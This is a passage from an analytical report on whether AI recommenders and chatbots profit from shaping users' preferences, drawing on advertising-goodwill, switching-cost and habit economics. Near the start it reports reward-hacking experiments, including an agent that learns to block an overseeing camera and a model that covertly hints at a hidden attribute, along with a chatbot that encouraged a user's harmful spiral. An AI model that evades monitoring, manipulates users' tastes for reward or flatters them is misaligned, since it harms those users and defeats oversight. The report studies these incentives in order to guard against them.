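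### Arguments since 2025

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, renewed the case for short horizons, though for a narrower purpose. They study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want, and they separate hacks that take a single step from hacks that need several steps together. Clickbait is a single-step hack, and converting Bob resembles a multi-step one. Their method trains a system on each step's reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. They acknowledge that it can't prevent single-step hacks such as telling users what they want to hear.

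One experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, but the agent can push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. The second point makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, so an agent that can plan far enough ahead should block the camera. With perfect forecasts, agents with a horizon of 1 did the intended task and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task without being long enough for the agent to learn to block the camera.

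The researchers also confirmed that scoring a model's actions by their later effects can undo the effect of a short horizon. A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while finances matched it only 70% of the time. Models trained on both steps together learned to hint at nationality in the rewritten text, but models trained on each step separately did not. The hints returned when the researchers scored each rewrite by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, even though training still covered one step at a time.

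Two papers from 2026 criticise short horizons from the user's point of view. *Position* (2026) argues that developers train chatbots on ratings of single sessions, which favour agreement and reassurance over the person's longer-term interests. It cites a widely reported account of a user whose late-night speculative chat grew into an all-consuming story over several days. The chatbot kept encouraging the user while their sleep and eating deteriorated.

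A longer horizon would help in such a case only if the harm eventually lowered the reward. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that when platforms do optimise for long-term value, they mostly measure it by retention or continued engagement. By that measure, several days of continuous use would look like a success until the person stopped. Over a longer horizon, clickbait lowers the reward because disillusioned readers give lower ratings, but Bob's conversion never does because the converted Bob is satisfied.

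## What do models of advertising say about investing in tastes?

A firm that advertises pays now for sales that partly come later, much as a system that converts Bob accepts bad ratings now for good ones later. In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow proposed treating advertising as an ordinary investment. In their model, advertising builds up a stock of goodwill, or favourable feeling towards the firm's product, which wears down over time like a machine. *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) sets out the model and uses it to work out how much firms in five industries should have advertised.

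### Goodwill as capital

Let G be the stock of goodwill, a the firm's spending on advertising per year, and d the rate at which goodwill wears off. If a dollar of advertising adds one unit of goodwill, the stock changes at the rate

a − dG

Let F(G) be the firm's yearly profit before it pays for advertising, and r the interest rate at which it discounts the future. The firm chooses its advertising to maximize the discounted total of F(G) − a.

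To find the best stock, consider one extra dollar of advertising. It adds a unit of goodwill, which raises yearly profit by F′(G), the marginal profit of goodwill. That extra profit shrinks at rate d as the goodwill wears off, and the firm also discounts it at rate r, so its total value today is F′(G)/(r + d). The firm gains by advertising more as long as this total exceeds the dollar it spent. At the best stock, therefore,

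F′(G) = r + d

A unit of goodwill, like a delivery van, must earn enough each year to cover its depreciation and the interest on the money tied up in it.

The rule also shows how large the stock should be relative to sales. Let p be the price, k the cost of making one more unit, and Q the quantity sold. Let β be the percentage by which Q rises when goodwill rises by 1%, so that one more unit of goodwill sells βQ/G more units of the product. Each of these earns p − k, which makes the marginal profit (p − k)βQ/G. Setting this equal to r + d and dividing by the value of sales, pQ, gives

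G/(pQ) = β(p − k) / [p(r + d)]

This is the form Grabowski uses. A monopolist that sets its most profitable price has a markup, (p − k)/p, of 1/η, where η is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The ratio of goodwill to sales is then

G/(pQ) = β / [η(r + d)]

With β = 0.1, η = 2, r = 5% a year and d = 50% a year, the firm should hold goodwill worth about 9% of its yearly sales and spend 4.5% of sales each year replacing what wears off. If goodwill wore off at only 10% a year, the firm should hold goodwill worth 33% of yearly sales and spend 3.3% of sales each year to maintain it.

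### The break-even rule again

The break-even rule for Bob says that shaping pays when γg > c(1 − γρ). An interest rate of r per step corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + r), and a decay rate of d per step leaves a share ρ = 1 − d. Dividing both sides of the rule by γ gives g > c(1/γ − ρ). Since 1/γ − ρ equals 1 + r − (1 − d), or r + d, shaping pays when

g/c > r + d

The left side is the return on a unit of preference change, just as F′(G) is the return on a dollar of goodwill. Bob's return is 90/110, or 0.82 per step, and his conversion doesn't wear off, so d = 0. Converting him is therefore worthwhile at any interest rate below 82% per step, or equivalently at any discount factor above 1/1.82 = 0.55, the same threshold as before. If the return is no higher than d, the change isn't worthwhile at any positive interest rate, which matches the earlier result that some changes fade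 too quickly for any system to gain from them.

The break-even rule determines whether to make a single change of fixed size, while in Nerlove and Arrow's model the firm chooses how much goodwill to hold. Each extra unit of goodwill usually earns less than the one before, so the firm stops adding more when the return on another unit has fallen to r + d.

Suppose a system can strengthen a person's taste for cookery videos by any amount G, at a cost of 1 point per unit. The taste earns 6√G points per step and a fifth of it wears off at each step. The marginal gain is 3/√G, which the system sets equal to r + 0.2:

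| Discount factor (γ) | Interest rate per step (r) | Best strength of the taste (G) | Upkeep per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.71 | 0.4 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 |

This example has no threshold, because the first small change always earns much more than it takes to make. A less patient system still shapes the person, but by less. A developer who lowers γ to prevent influence may therefore remove large changes and leave small ones.

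In the model, if each dollar always buys the same amount of goodwill, a firm below its target should close the gap at once and then pay only for upkeep. In the last row of the table, the system would spend 100 points in the first step and 20 in each later one. A firm above its target should stop advertising until its goodwill falls to the target.

If the cost per unit rises with the amount added in one step, it is best to add gradually. Suppose adding x units in a step costs x²/100 points. Adding 100 units at once costs 100 points, while adding 10 units in each of ten steps costs 10 points in total, ignoring fading. The system has to balance this saving against the gains it loses by waiting. People also often tolerate a slight change in what they see better than an abrupt one, so slow influence may be more profitable. A slow drift in someone's tastes therefore doesn't show that the incentive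 behind it is weak.

An end date also changes the firm's plan. Artzrouni and Cassagnard solve a version of the model with a fixed number of periods. When the horizon is long enough, the firm holds goodwill steady for a while, then lets it run down as the end approaches. When the horizon is short, the firm adjusts its goodwill once, in the first period, and then lets it decay. Likewise, there is less reason to invest in Bob's preferences near the end of a session.

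Firms can't be sure how well an advertisement will work or how fast people will forget it. *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty* calls advertising a "risky investment" and finds that risk-averse firms advertise less. A system trained to maximise its expected total reward is not risk-averse, so it would lack this restraint.

### How long advertising lasts

Early estimates of d suggested that goodwill was fairly durable. Several influential studies from the 1960s and early 1970s found that 15% to 50% of advertising's effect wore off per year in certain industries (surveyed in Bagwell 2003, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*).

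Darral Clarke showed in 1976 that much of this apparent durability arose because many researchers had used yearly totals. The longer the interval each data point covers, the longer the effect of advertising appears to last. Using studies with shorter intervals, Clarke concluded that advertising affects sales for 3 to 15 months. Leone (1995), in *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover*, corrected the published estimates for this bias and arrived at 6 to 9 months.

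Leaving out product quality can also make advertising's effects look more durable than they are. Firms with better products may advertise more and also keep their customers longer, in which case some of the loyalty attributed to advertising is due to the product. Bagwell describes a study of 417 firms by Landes and Rosenfield (1994), which found that estimates of durability were too high unless they allowed for lasting differences between firms.

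Fry, Broadbent and Dixon (1999), in *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias*, translate Leone's result into a half-life of 7 to 12 weeks. The share surviving from one week to the next, ρ, is 0.5 raised to the power of one over the half-life, or about 0.91 to 0.94. These values fall between the 0.80 and 0.956 per week found in the chatbot experiments on political attitudes, although those experiments measured opinions and the advertising studies measured sales.

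At this rate of fading, a firm's patience hardly matters. With ρ = 0.9 per week, d is 0.1, while an interest rate of 10% a year is only about 0.2% a week, so a dollar of advertising must return about 10.2 cents in its first week. A much less patient firm, with an interest rate of 50% a year, would need about 10.8 cents.

Some brand preferences last far longer. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved, using records of where they had lived and which packaged goods they bought. Neighbours who shop in the same place see the same products, prices and advertising, so if one of them grew up elsewhere and still buys the brands popular there, past experience is the likely cause.

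Bronnenberg and colleagues found that preferences formed by past experience explain 40% of the differences in brands' market shares between places, and that experiences from 50 years earlier still affected what people bought. Their simulations suggest that these preferences give established brands a lasting advantage and make it hard for new ones to enter.

The interest rate matters a great deal for a preference this durable. If a preference lost half its strength in 20 years, d would be 3.4% a year. A firm with an interest rate of 10% would then need a return of 13.4% a year to justify creating it, and a firm with a rate of 50% would need about four times as much.

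The two findings are compatible because they concern different influences. Clarke and Leone measured the effects of seeing advertisements, while the migrants had spent years surrounded by a brand, and many had presumably bought and used it. Customers may also stay with a brand because leaving is difficult or expensive, which requires a different model. For AI systems, the comparison suggests that the effects of a few persuasive messages may fade within months, while years of daily use could have much longer-lasting effects. Nobody has yet followed users of AI systems for long enough to check.

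### Whether advertising pays

The model describes what a firm should do, and firms may do something else. Grabowski estimated β and d for cigarettes, soft drinks, cereals, beer and petrol, and calculated the share of sales each industry should have spent on advertising. The calculated shares were close to actual spending in cigarettes (7.1% of sales), soft drinks (5.7%) and cereals (14.1%). This supports the idea that firms invest in goodwill sensibly, but the study used yearly data, which have the problem Clarke identified, and an educational foundation of the American advertising agencies' association paid for it.

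A much larger study, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman's *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), came to the opposite conclusion. It combined five years of sales records from 12,671 American shops with data on television advertising for 288 established brands. Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of advertising. The researchers therefore removed the usual differences between shops, seasons and months and used the remaining variation in advertising. Much of that variation has little to do with local demand, because it comes from the way stations sell airtime, often long in advance and in bulk. As a check, they compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly the same results.

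For the median brand, a 1% rise in the advertising stock increased sales by 0.014%. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier surveys of published studies had reported averages above 0.15%, more than ten times this median.

Shapiro and colleagues then calculated profits, assuming that firms keep 30% of the retail price as margin and that 90% of the advertising effect survives each week. For the median brand, a typical week of advertising lost 88% of the money spent on it. Only 12% of brands made a profit on such a week, and about a third made more profit with their whole advertising schedule than they would have without advertising. By the break-even rule, a dollar of advertising had to return about 10 cents in its first week, but the median brand's returned about 1.2 cents.

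The Nerlove–Arrow formula leads to a similar conclusion. With β = 0.014 and a margin of 30%, maintaining the optimal stock of goodwill would take about 0.4% of sales, while the median brand spent 2.8% on advertising. The comparison is rough because it combines medians from different distributions, but it implies that many firms hold too much goodwill and would gain by letting some of it wear off.

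Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their jobs if advertising turns out not to work, or may have learned from misleading studies that it does. When the researchers compared sales and advertising without removing the differences between shops and seasons, their median estimate of advertising's effect was 0.030, more than twice the estimate with those differences removed. The concern about jobs doesn't apply to a recommender, but one trained on its own logs could be misled in a similar way and overestimate g. Randomly varying what it shows would reduce that error.

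Competition also lowers the return. The marketing researcher Jean-Jacques Lambin studied 107 brands in eight Western European countries in the 1960s. According to Bagwell, he found that a brand's advertising raised its own sales and lowered those of its rivals, but rivals often responded with more advertising, so the effects tended to cancel out. If several AI systems tried to move the same person's tastes in different directions, each might gain little for its effort.

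None of this shows that influence by AI systems would be unprofitable. Shapiro and colleagues studied advertisements that went to everyone watching and promoted brands that most viewers already knew. They leave open the possibility that advertisements aimed at individuals would do better.

### Google and the users who stopped looking at ads

Google's search advertising is a closer parallel to a recommender, because the same company chooses what people see and earns money from their clicks. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the way its ads change users. Users who see poor ads learn to ignore all ads (ads blindness), while users who see good ones become more willing to click (sightedness).

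An ordinary experiment can't easily separate these changes from the immediate effect of showing more or different advertisements. So after a treatment that could last months, the researchers showed the treated and comparison groups identical advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from the earlier advertisements' effect on users.

That method gives an answer only when the treatment ends, so the researchers also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they randomly selected a new set of users who normally saw the standard advertisements and showed them the altered version for that day only. These users had not seen the altered version before, while the long-term group was used to it, so the difference between the groups on any day showed how much the long-term group had changed.

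*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and settled there. All ten paths fitted exponential curves with the same learning rate. The Nerlove–Arrow equation predicts this shape, because if a firm holds its advertising steady, goodwill approaches a/d (advertising divided by goodwill's depreciation rate) and closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period. The paper attributes the change in willingness to click to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked, measured by their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

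Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing the formula that ranks advertisements to count the long-term effect of showing each one. Over two years it also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Short experiments tend to favour more advertisements, so the cut gave up revenue at first in return for more attention from users later. Hohnhold and colleagues report that it was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures from which to calculate c or g.

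Google was shaping its users by the definition used here, since it chose advertisements partly for their effect on how people would respond later. Few people would object, because Google made users more willing to click by showing them better advertisements. As with YouTube's viewing-time scores, the long horizon is built into the score, because the ranking formula includes a prediction of how users will change.

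Short experiments can badly understate such effects. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine groups, which heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The most exposed group heard more than twice as many advertisements as the least exposed. Listeners' sensitivity to the amount of advertising over the whole period was three times as great as a short experiment would have shown. A company that relied on a short test would therefore predict only a third of the listening it would lose by adding advertisements.

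### Does advertising change tastes at all?

The evidence so far concerns sales and clicks, and economists disagree about how advertising affects them. The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertising changes what people want. In the 1960s, economists at the University of Chicago and their allies developed a rival, informative view, which holds that people learn from advertising what products exist, where to find them and what they cost. Phillip Nelson extended this view to advertisements that contain no facts. He argued that a firm whose product wins repeat customers gains the most from a first purchase and so has the most reason to advertise, which makes the presence of an advertisement a sign of quality.

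George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that advertising need not change tastes, even when it conveys no information. In their account, people use a product to produce something they want, such as prestige, and advertising makes each unit of the product yield more of it. Becker and Kevin Murphy made a related argument in 1993, treating advertisements as goods in their own right that make the advertised product more enjoyable. An advertisement can be unpleasant to watch and still increase the desire for the product.

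Sales figures alone can't show whether advertising changes tastes. In one of Bagwell's examples, advertising multiplies the amount each buyer would pay. The firm faces the same demand whether the multiplier reflects a new taste or a fixed taste for prestige. Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view of advertising holds in all settings. Google's users seem to fit the informative view best, since they learned from experience whether its advertisements were worth a click.

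The disagreement makes little difference to the investment calculation, because the firm needs to know only c, g, r and d. All three accounts describe shaping, since beliefs and past exposure count as part of a preference state. The disagreement does matter for judging whether the investment is good for the person.

In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman tried to judge advertising without deciding which tastes were the right ones. Suppose a monopolist sells 100 units at $10 each, and each costs $4 to make. Advertising that costs $55 lets it sell 102 units at $10.50. Its profit before advertising rises by $63, so it gains $8. But $50 of the $63 comes from charging more to people who would have bought the product anyway, which creates no value. The two extra units are worth only about $12 or $13 more than they cost to make, whether we use people's tastes from before or after the advertising,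 so the $55 is mostly wasted by either standard. Dixit and Norman proved that a monopolist's advertising is excessive whenever it raises the price.

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that this leaves out a benefit. If advertising gives the product prestige, the original buyers may enjoy their 100 units more. If that extra enjoyment were worth $80, the advertising would be worthwhile for society. By this reasoning, a monopolist may advertise too little, because it can't charge for all the enjoyment it creates.

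In Bob's case, we could follow Stigler and Becker and say that his preferences never change, because he was always disposed to dislike conspiracy content at first and like it after exposure, as some people are with olives. His ratings before and after conversion would then reflect the same preferences, and real-time reward could add them up. Dixit and Norman would instead judge everything by one set of tastes, either the original or the later ones. These two standards nearly agree in their analysis because they consider small increases in advertising, which change tastes only slightly. Bob's tastes reverse, so the two standards give opposite verdicts.

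## What do models of switching costs and habit say about investing in customers?

A firm can keep a customer who doesn't particularly like its product if moving to another supplier would take money, time or effort. Economists call these switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey, describes them as investments that a customer has made with one seller and would have to repeat with another. The customer may have bought equipment, learned to use a product or built up frequent-flyer points. Someone who has spent months teaching an AI assistant their preferences is in a similar position.

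Winning such customers is an investment of the same kind as converting Bob.

### Bargains first, high prices later

Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory in the 1980s, using two-period models. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), competing products are identical until a buyer's first purchase, after which that buyer would lose something by switching. Sellers' prices in the second period can then be as high as a cartel's, and the prospect of those profits makes sellers compete hard for customers in the first.

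Suppose that two suppliers can each provide a service for $10 a year, that customers need it for two years, and that they would pay up to $4 to avoid changing supplier after the first year. In the second year the rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so the existing supplier can charge just under $14. Both suppliers know this in the first year, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $6. The customer pays about $20 over the two years, which is what the service costs to provide.

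With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, next year's $4 is worth $3.60 now, so the first price falls only to $6.40. In the break-even rule, the cost c is 3.60 and the gain g is 4 and lasts only one year, so γ* is c/g, or 0.9. Competition has raised the cost of winning the customer until the investment just breaks even. A less patient supplier, with γ = 0.5, would charge at least $8 and win no customers.

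In this simple model, it makes no difference whether customers look ahead. A customer who thinks only about the first price chooses the cheapest supplier and gets the same deal as one who plans for both years.

Farrell and Klemperer list several reasons why real customers may do worse. The first price might have to be negative, and paying customers to sign up attracts people who never come back. Firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of lower prices. They can also exploit customers through poor quality, which is harder to write into a contract than a price. If people can choose how much to buy, they buy too much when the price is low and too little when it is high.

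### Harvesting old customers and investing in new ones

Over many periods, a firm has old customers to profit from (harvesting) and new ones to win (investing). Farrell and Klemperer describe a market that any firm can enter, where each customer has a fixed chance of still needing the product in the next period. The table applies their formulas to the $10 service and the $4 switching cost, with nine out of ten customers remaining each period.

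| Discount factor (γ) | Price for new customers | Price for old customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $14.00 |
| 0.5 | $8.20 | $12.20 |
| 0.9 | $6.76 | $10.76 |
| 0.99 | $6.44 | $10.44 |

A firm that ignores future profits (γ = 0) charges its old customers as much as it can and gives new ones no discount. More patient firms offer new customers better prices, which limits how much any firm can charge its old customers before they leave.

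The present value of what a firm can extract from an old customer is $4 in every row. *The Value of Switching Costs* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos, 2013) reaches a similar result for a monopolist that faces new entrants in every later period. If all customers have the same switching cost, the monopolist earns no more in total than it would if the market lasted for one period.

Firms often have to charge everyone the same price, and must then compromise between harvesting old customers and investing in new ones. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, modelled two such firms in a market where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. They found that prices and profits are higher than without switching costs. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the firm that won more customers in the last period charges more in this one, because it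 has more to harvest. It then loses ground to its smaller rival until their shares settle. The price they settle at is lower when firms are more patient, when the market grows faster and when customers turn over more quickly.

Whether prices settle down depends on the details of the model. In the variant in *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs* (1996), customers have a limited lifetime, and the two firms may take turns charging a high price to old customers and a low one to win the next generation.

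Supermarkets provide some evidence that patience matters. A firm short of cash behaves as if it faced a very high interest rate, or equivalently a low γ. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1996 study by Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein, who found that during recessions the American supermarket chains under the most financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains, giving up future customers for money now.

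### When switching costs lower prices

Beggs and Klemperer's result became the conventional view, but later work showed that it doesn't always hold. Cabral (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing in Customer Markets with Switching Costs*, studies two sellers who can charge their own customers and their rival's customers different prices. Buyers' tastes vary from period to period, so some of them switch. In an earlier version of the paper (2012), he derives the price each seller should charge as

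(the price that maximises current profit) − γV

where V is how much more a customer is worth to a seller in future if they buy from it now. The first term contains the harvesting and the second the investing.

Suppose that each seller would charge $10 above its costs if switching were free, and that a buyer's preference for one seller over the other is equally likely to be worth anything from −$10 to +$10. With a switching cost of $6, Cabral's formulas give V = $4, and the buyer stays with the same seller 60% of the time. Prices above cost are then:

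| Discount factor (γ) | Buyer's current seller | Rival | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $8.00 | $10.40 |
| 0.5 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $8.40 |
| 0.9 | $8.40 | $4.40 | $6.80 |

Here the switching cost lowers the average price whenever γ is above 0.1. Buyers also pay the switching cost 40% of the time, which adds an average of $2.40, so they are better off at γ = 0.9 but worse off at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the sellers' combined future takings from this buyer fall from $100 to $68, because they bid so much for the chance to charge a locked-in buyer more.

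Cabral proves more generally that average prices fall when switching costs are small and rise when they are large. If sellers are patient enough, prices fall at any level of switching cost. But when buyers strongly prefer one seller, a small switching cost raises the average price unless the sellers' γ is above about a half. He also finds that a seller gains by making it slightly harder for its own customers to leave, but sellers lose if they all do so.

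A fall in prices doesn't prove that sellers are looking ahead. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* (Arie and Grieco, 2014) considers firms that charge everyone the same price. When switching costs are low, most of the people a small brand could win with a price cut bought something else last time. The switching cost acts like a tax on them, so the brand lowers its price to compensate. Even a myopic firm would do this if its market share were below average. Patient firms have a further reason to cut prices.

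Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, tested the conventional view with data on purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. Shoppers can freely switch brands but tend to buy the one they bought last time, which the researchers treat as a psychological switching cost. Arie and Grieco report that the estimated cost for the median household was 12% of the price of margarine and 21% of the price of orange juice. When Dubé and colleagues put estimates of this kind into a model of competing brands, prices fell when switching costs were introduced and rose only when those costs became large. The estimated costs were in the range that lowered prices.

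This result comes from a simulation that, like most work of its kind, assumes shoppers don't think about future prices. Evidence from an actual change in switching costs points in the opposite direction. American businesses that changed telephone company used to lose their toll-free numbers, which many had printed in their advertisements. Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices once customers could keep their numbers, and cut them most on larger contracts. Cabral's model allows for both findings, since switching costs are much larger, relative to the price, for a business that would lose a well-known telephone number than for a shopper trying a new orange juice.

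### Habit

An addictive product gives the seller a reason to invest in customers even if switching is free, because buying it now makes people want more of it later. Suppose each unit costs $2 to make and customers buy 12 − p units at a price of p dollars. The seller maximises this year's profit by charging $7, which sells 5 units and earns $25. Now suppose each unit customers buy this year makes them want half a unit more next year, whatever the price. A seller that valued next year's profit as highly as this year's would charge $5.33 now and $8.67 next year.

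Compared with charging $7, the lower price costs the seller $2.78 this year and brings in $5.38 more next year. Some reduction is worthwhile at any γ above zero, but a less patient seller would make a smaller one. In the earlier example of a taste for cookery videos, patience also determined how much to invest, not whether to invest.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy argued that a tobacco company with some control over prices should raise its price at once if it expects future demand to fall, because it then has less reason to invest in future customers. They estimated that smokers' long-run response to a price change was almost twice their short-run response, as one would expect if smoking now makes people smoke more later. They also found that people smoked less when future prices would be higher, which suggests that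 some smokers look ahead.

Many online services are free, so their owners invest in customers through design instead of low prices. In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim model platforms that can make their services more addictive. A more addictive service benefits people less overall but makes each extra minute on it more attractive. When people have little attention to spare, more competition can make services more addictive, because each platform tries to take users' time from the others.

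*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) contains a worked example with the same result. A score measures a user's interest in an app. Below 0 means no interest, 0 to 6 means healthy use and above 6 means addiction. If rival apps switch to more addictive content, they hold people for longer but attract fewer new visits. The app's best policy then becomes more addictive too, and the user interacts with it more often. In both models, rivals make the influence stronger, whereas in the simplest switching-cost model they compensate the customer for it.

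It is harder to establish whether people are addicted to such services in the way smokers are. According to *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers on social media, it is easier to show that platforms profit from long use and design for it than to show addiction. It cites a review of 43 papers that identified eleven kinds of design that capture attention in harmful ways. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) warns against ignoring addictive content and against assuming that all content is addictive, and adds that even a well-meaning platform can misjudge which content is addictive. It compares people who announce that they are deleting their accounts to smokers who quit cold turkey. For the platform, losing these users is the same risk as Bob leaving, and the risk grows as people come to doubt that they can use the service in moderation.

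### Would customers or rivals claim the gain first?

An economist might object that nobody should expect to profit by shaping people's preferences. Customers who foresee the later price will demand a better deal at the start, and rivals will offer one, so customers will get the gain.

Competition affects who profits from influencing a customer, but it doesn't imply that there will be less influence. In the two-year example, competition eliminates the suppliers' profits, but the customer still ends up locked in and paying $14. Suppose two systems with γ = 0.9 were competing to convert Bob, and he would stay with whichever one did it. The later gains would be worth 810 points and converting him would lose 110, so each system could give up as many as 700 points to treat him very well before converting him.

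Foresight could protect Bob from influence, because he doesn't now want to be converted and could refuse to use the system. With ordinary switching costs, however, foresight often doesn't help customers. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) found that customers who look ahead respond less to an early price cut, because they know that a firm with many customers will charge more later. This weakens firms' reason to cut prices. In Cabral's model, when buyers strongly prefer one seller and sellers are impatient, buyers who care fully about the future face twice the price increase that short-sighted buyers do. The forward-looking buyers know that if they left, they would probably come back and pay the switching cost again.

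Users of an AI system are also less likely than a telephone company's customers to foresee what will happen. The telephone customers at least see later prices when they arrive. No bill shows that a chatbot is gradually changing what someone enjoys or believes, and only some people notice and cut back. Even those who notice may put off leaving, as the naive people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's work put off their reports. Once a preference has changed, the person may no longer see anything to complain about.

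Rivals may also have little to offer. If the existing service is free, another company can undercut it only by paying people, which raises the problem that Farrell and Klemperer describe. A new assistant also knows nothing about the user at first, so it may seem worse even if it would be better after a month. Customers who could leave easily don't necessarily help the others. Biglaiser and colleagues found that having more of them raises an established firm's profits, because they make it more expensive for entrants to attract customers with high switching costs.

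So a system is likely to keep the gain from shaping a user's preferences when the change is gradual, the service is free and the system's knowledge of the user is hard to transfer. Many AI assistants and recommenders fit this description. The economists' objection is stronger where people pay for a service, compare it regularly with others and can take their data with them.

### Tied customers and changed tastes

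A customer who stays only because leaving is a nuisance would switch to an equally good rival if switching were free. Bob, once converted, is not tied to any supplier and would happily switch too, but his taste has changed, so he would want the rival to show him conspiracy content.

Switching costs and habits can be hard to tell apart in data. In Arie and Grieco's model, it makes no difference whether a customer gains something by buying the same brand again, as with a habit, or loses something by changing. A customer who at first stays because of a switching cost may also end up with a real preference for the product, because people come to prefer products they have chosen or received.

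In both cases, a myopic system exploits existing ties or tastes, while a more patient one gives up more to create them. But the benefits of patience differ. In a market that any firm can enter, a $4 switching cost is worth $4 in total to the firm, however patient it is, because a customer facing a lasting higher price would pay the $4 once to switch. If the customer instead came to value the firm's product at $4 more per period than any rival's, the firm could collect an extra $4 every period, worth $40 in total to a firm with γ = 0.9 and $400 to one with γ = 0.99.

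That calculation assumes that rivals can't supply what the person now likes. If they can, the system that invested in changing the taste may not receive the return. Suppose that after each step in which converted Bob rates the content, there is a 50% chance that he moves to another service that shows the same thing. At γ = 0.9, converting him would earn the system about 64 points, while leaving him alone would earn 100 if he stayed. A system therefore has the strongest incentive to change someone's taste when only it can satisfy the new one, such as an attachment to a particular chatbot's personality, or when it can also make it hard for them to leave.

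The idea of compensating people in advance is also less clear when their tastes change. The telephone customer who gets a bargain in the first year and pays a high price in the second values money the same way in both, so we can add up the two years to see whether they gained. Bob's ratings before and after conversion come from different preferences, so 700 points of good treatment now might not make up for what he would lose by his present standards.

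Making it easier to leave helps tied users more than converted ones. AT&T and MCI cut their prices when customers could take their numbers elsewhere, and a rule letting people move their chat history between AI assistants might help tied users in the same way. Converted Bob could move his history too, but a new assistant that learned from it would find that he likes conspiracy content.

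## Why can it pay to make a person more predictable?

A system can gain when a person picks their favourite more reliably, even if they like everything exactly as much as before. This differs from the case of converted Bob, who is worth more to the system because he rates its content more highly, and from that of a customer with high switching costs, who is worth more because leaving is a nuisance.

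### The value of a consistent chooser

Suppose a music service offers Bob two songs at each step. He rates one of them 1 and the other 0, and the service's reward is his rating of the song he picks. People don't always pick what they rate highest, since they may be distracted, in a hurry or unsure. Economists often describe this with the logit rule, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its rating. With these two songs, Bob picks the better one with probability

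e^λ / (e^λ + 1)

Here λ is his choice consistency. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ rises he picks the better song more often. The table compares each value with a starting point of λ = 1, and the last column assumes a permanent change that costs 1 point.

| Choice consistency (λ) | Chance of picking the better song | Gain per step (g) | Break-even discount factor (γ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | – | – |
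| 2 | 88% | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Raising λ from 1 to 4 earns the service an extra 0.25 per step. Bob doesn't like either song more than before, but the service wastes fewer recommendations. If Bob's new consistency wore off by more than about a quarter at each step, the change would not be worthwhile however patient the service was.

The gain is limited, because Bob can't do better than always picking his favourite. It also depends on Bob making the choice himself. A service that knew which song he preferred, and could play it without asking, would earn 1 at every step and gain nothing from making him more consistent. A service that shows a page of videos or search results can gain, because the person picks from the list.

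Consistency also makes it easier for the service to infer what Bob likes. If λ = 4, the first song he picks is his favourite 98% of the time. If λ = 1, the service would have to observe 11 choices and go by the majority to be right 95% of the time.

The service would lose from this change if a record label paid it to promote the song Bob likes less, because it would earn that fee 27% of the time at λ = 1 but only 2% at λ = 4. The incentive to make people more consistent therefore applies to systems whose reward rises with the person's own ratings. When the service is rewarded for Bob's ratings, he benefits too, since he hears his favourite more often. The change is more worrying if a person becomes more consistent only by acquiring different tastes.

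### Are people with extreme views easier to predict?

Russell says in *Human Compatible* that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm that maximises clicks would get more of them by making people more extreme. Carey and colleagues suggest that emotional users may also be easier to predict, in which case a similar algorithm would gain by making people more emotional.

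Under the logit rule, a person's choice between two items depends only on λ multiplied by the gap between their ratings, so a bigger gap has the same effect on choices as a higher λ. Suppose a moderate reader rates two political articles 0.6 and 0.4, while a partisan rates them 1 and 0. With λ = 4 for both, the moderate picks their preferred article 69% of the time and the partisan 98% of the time.

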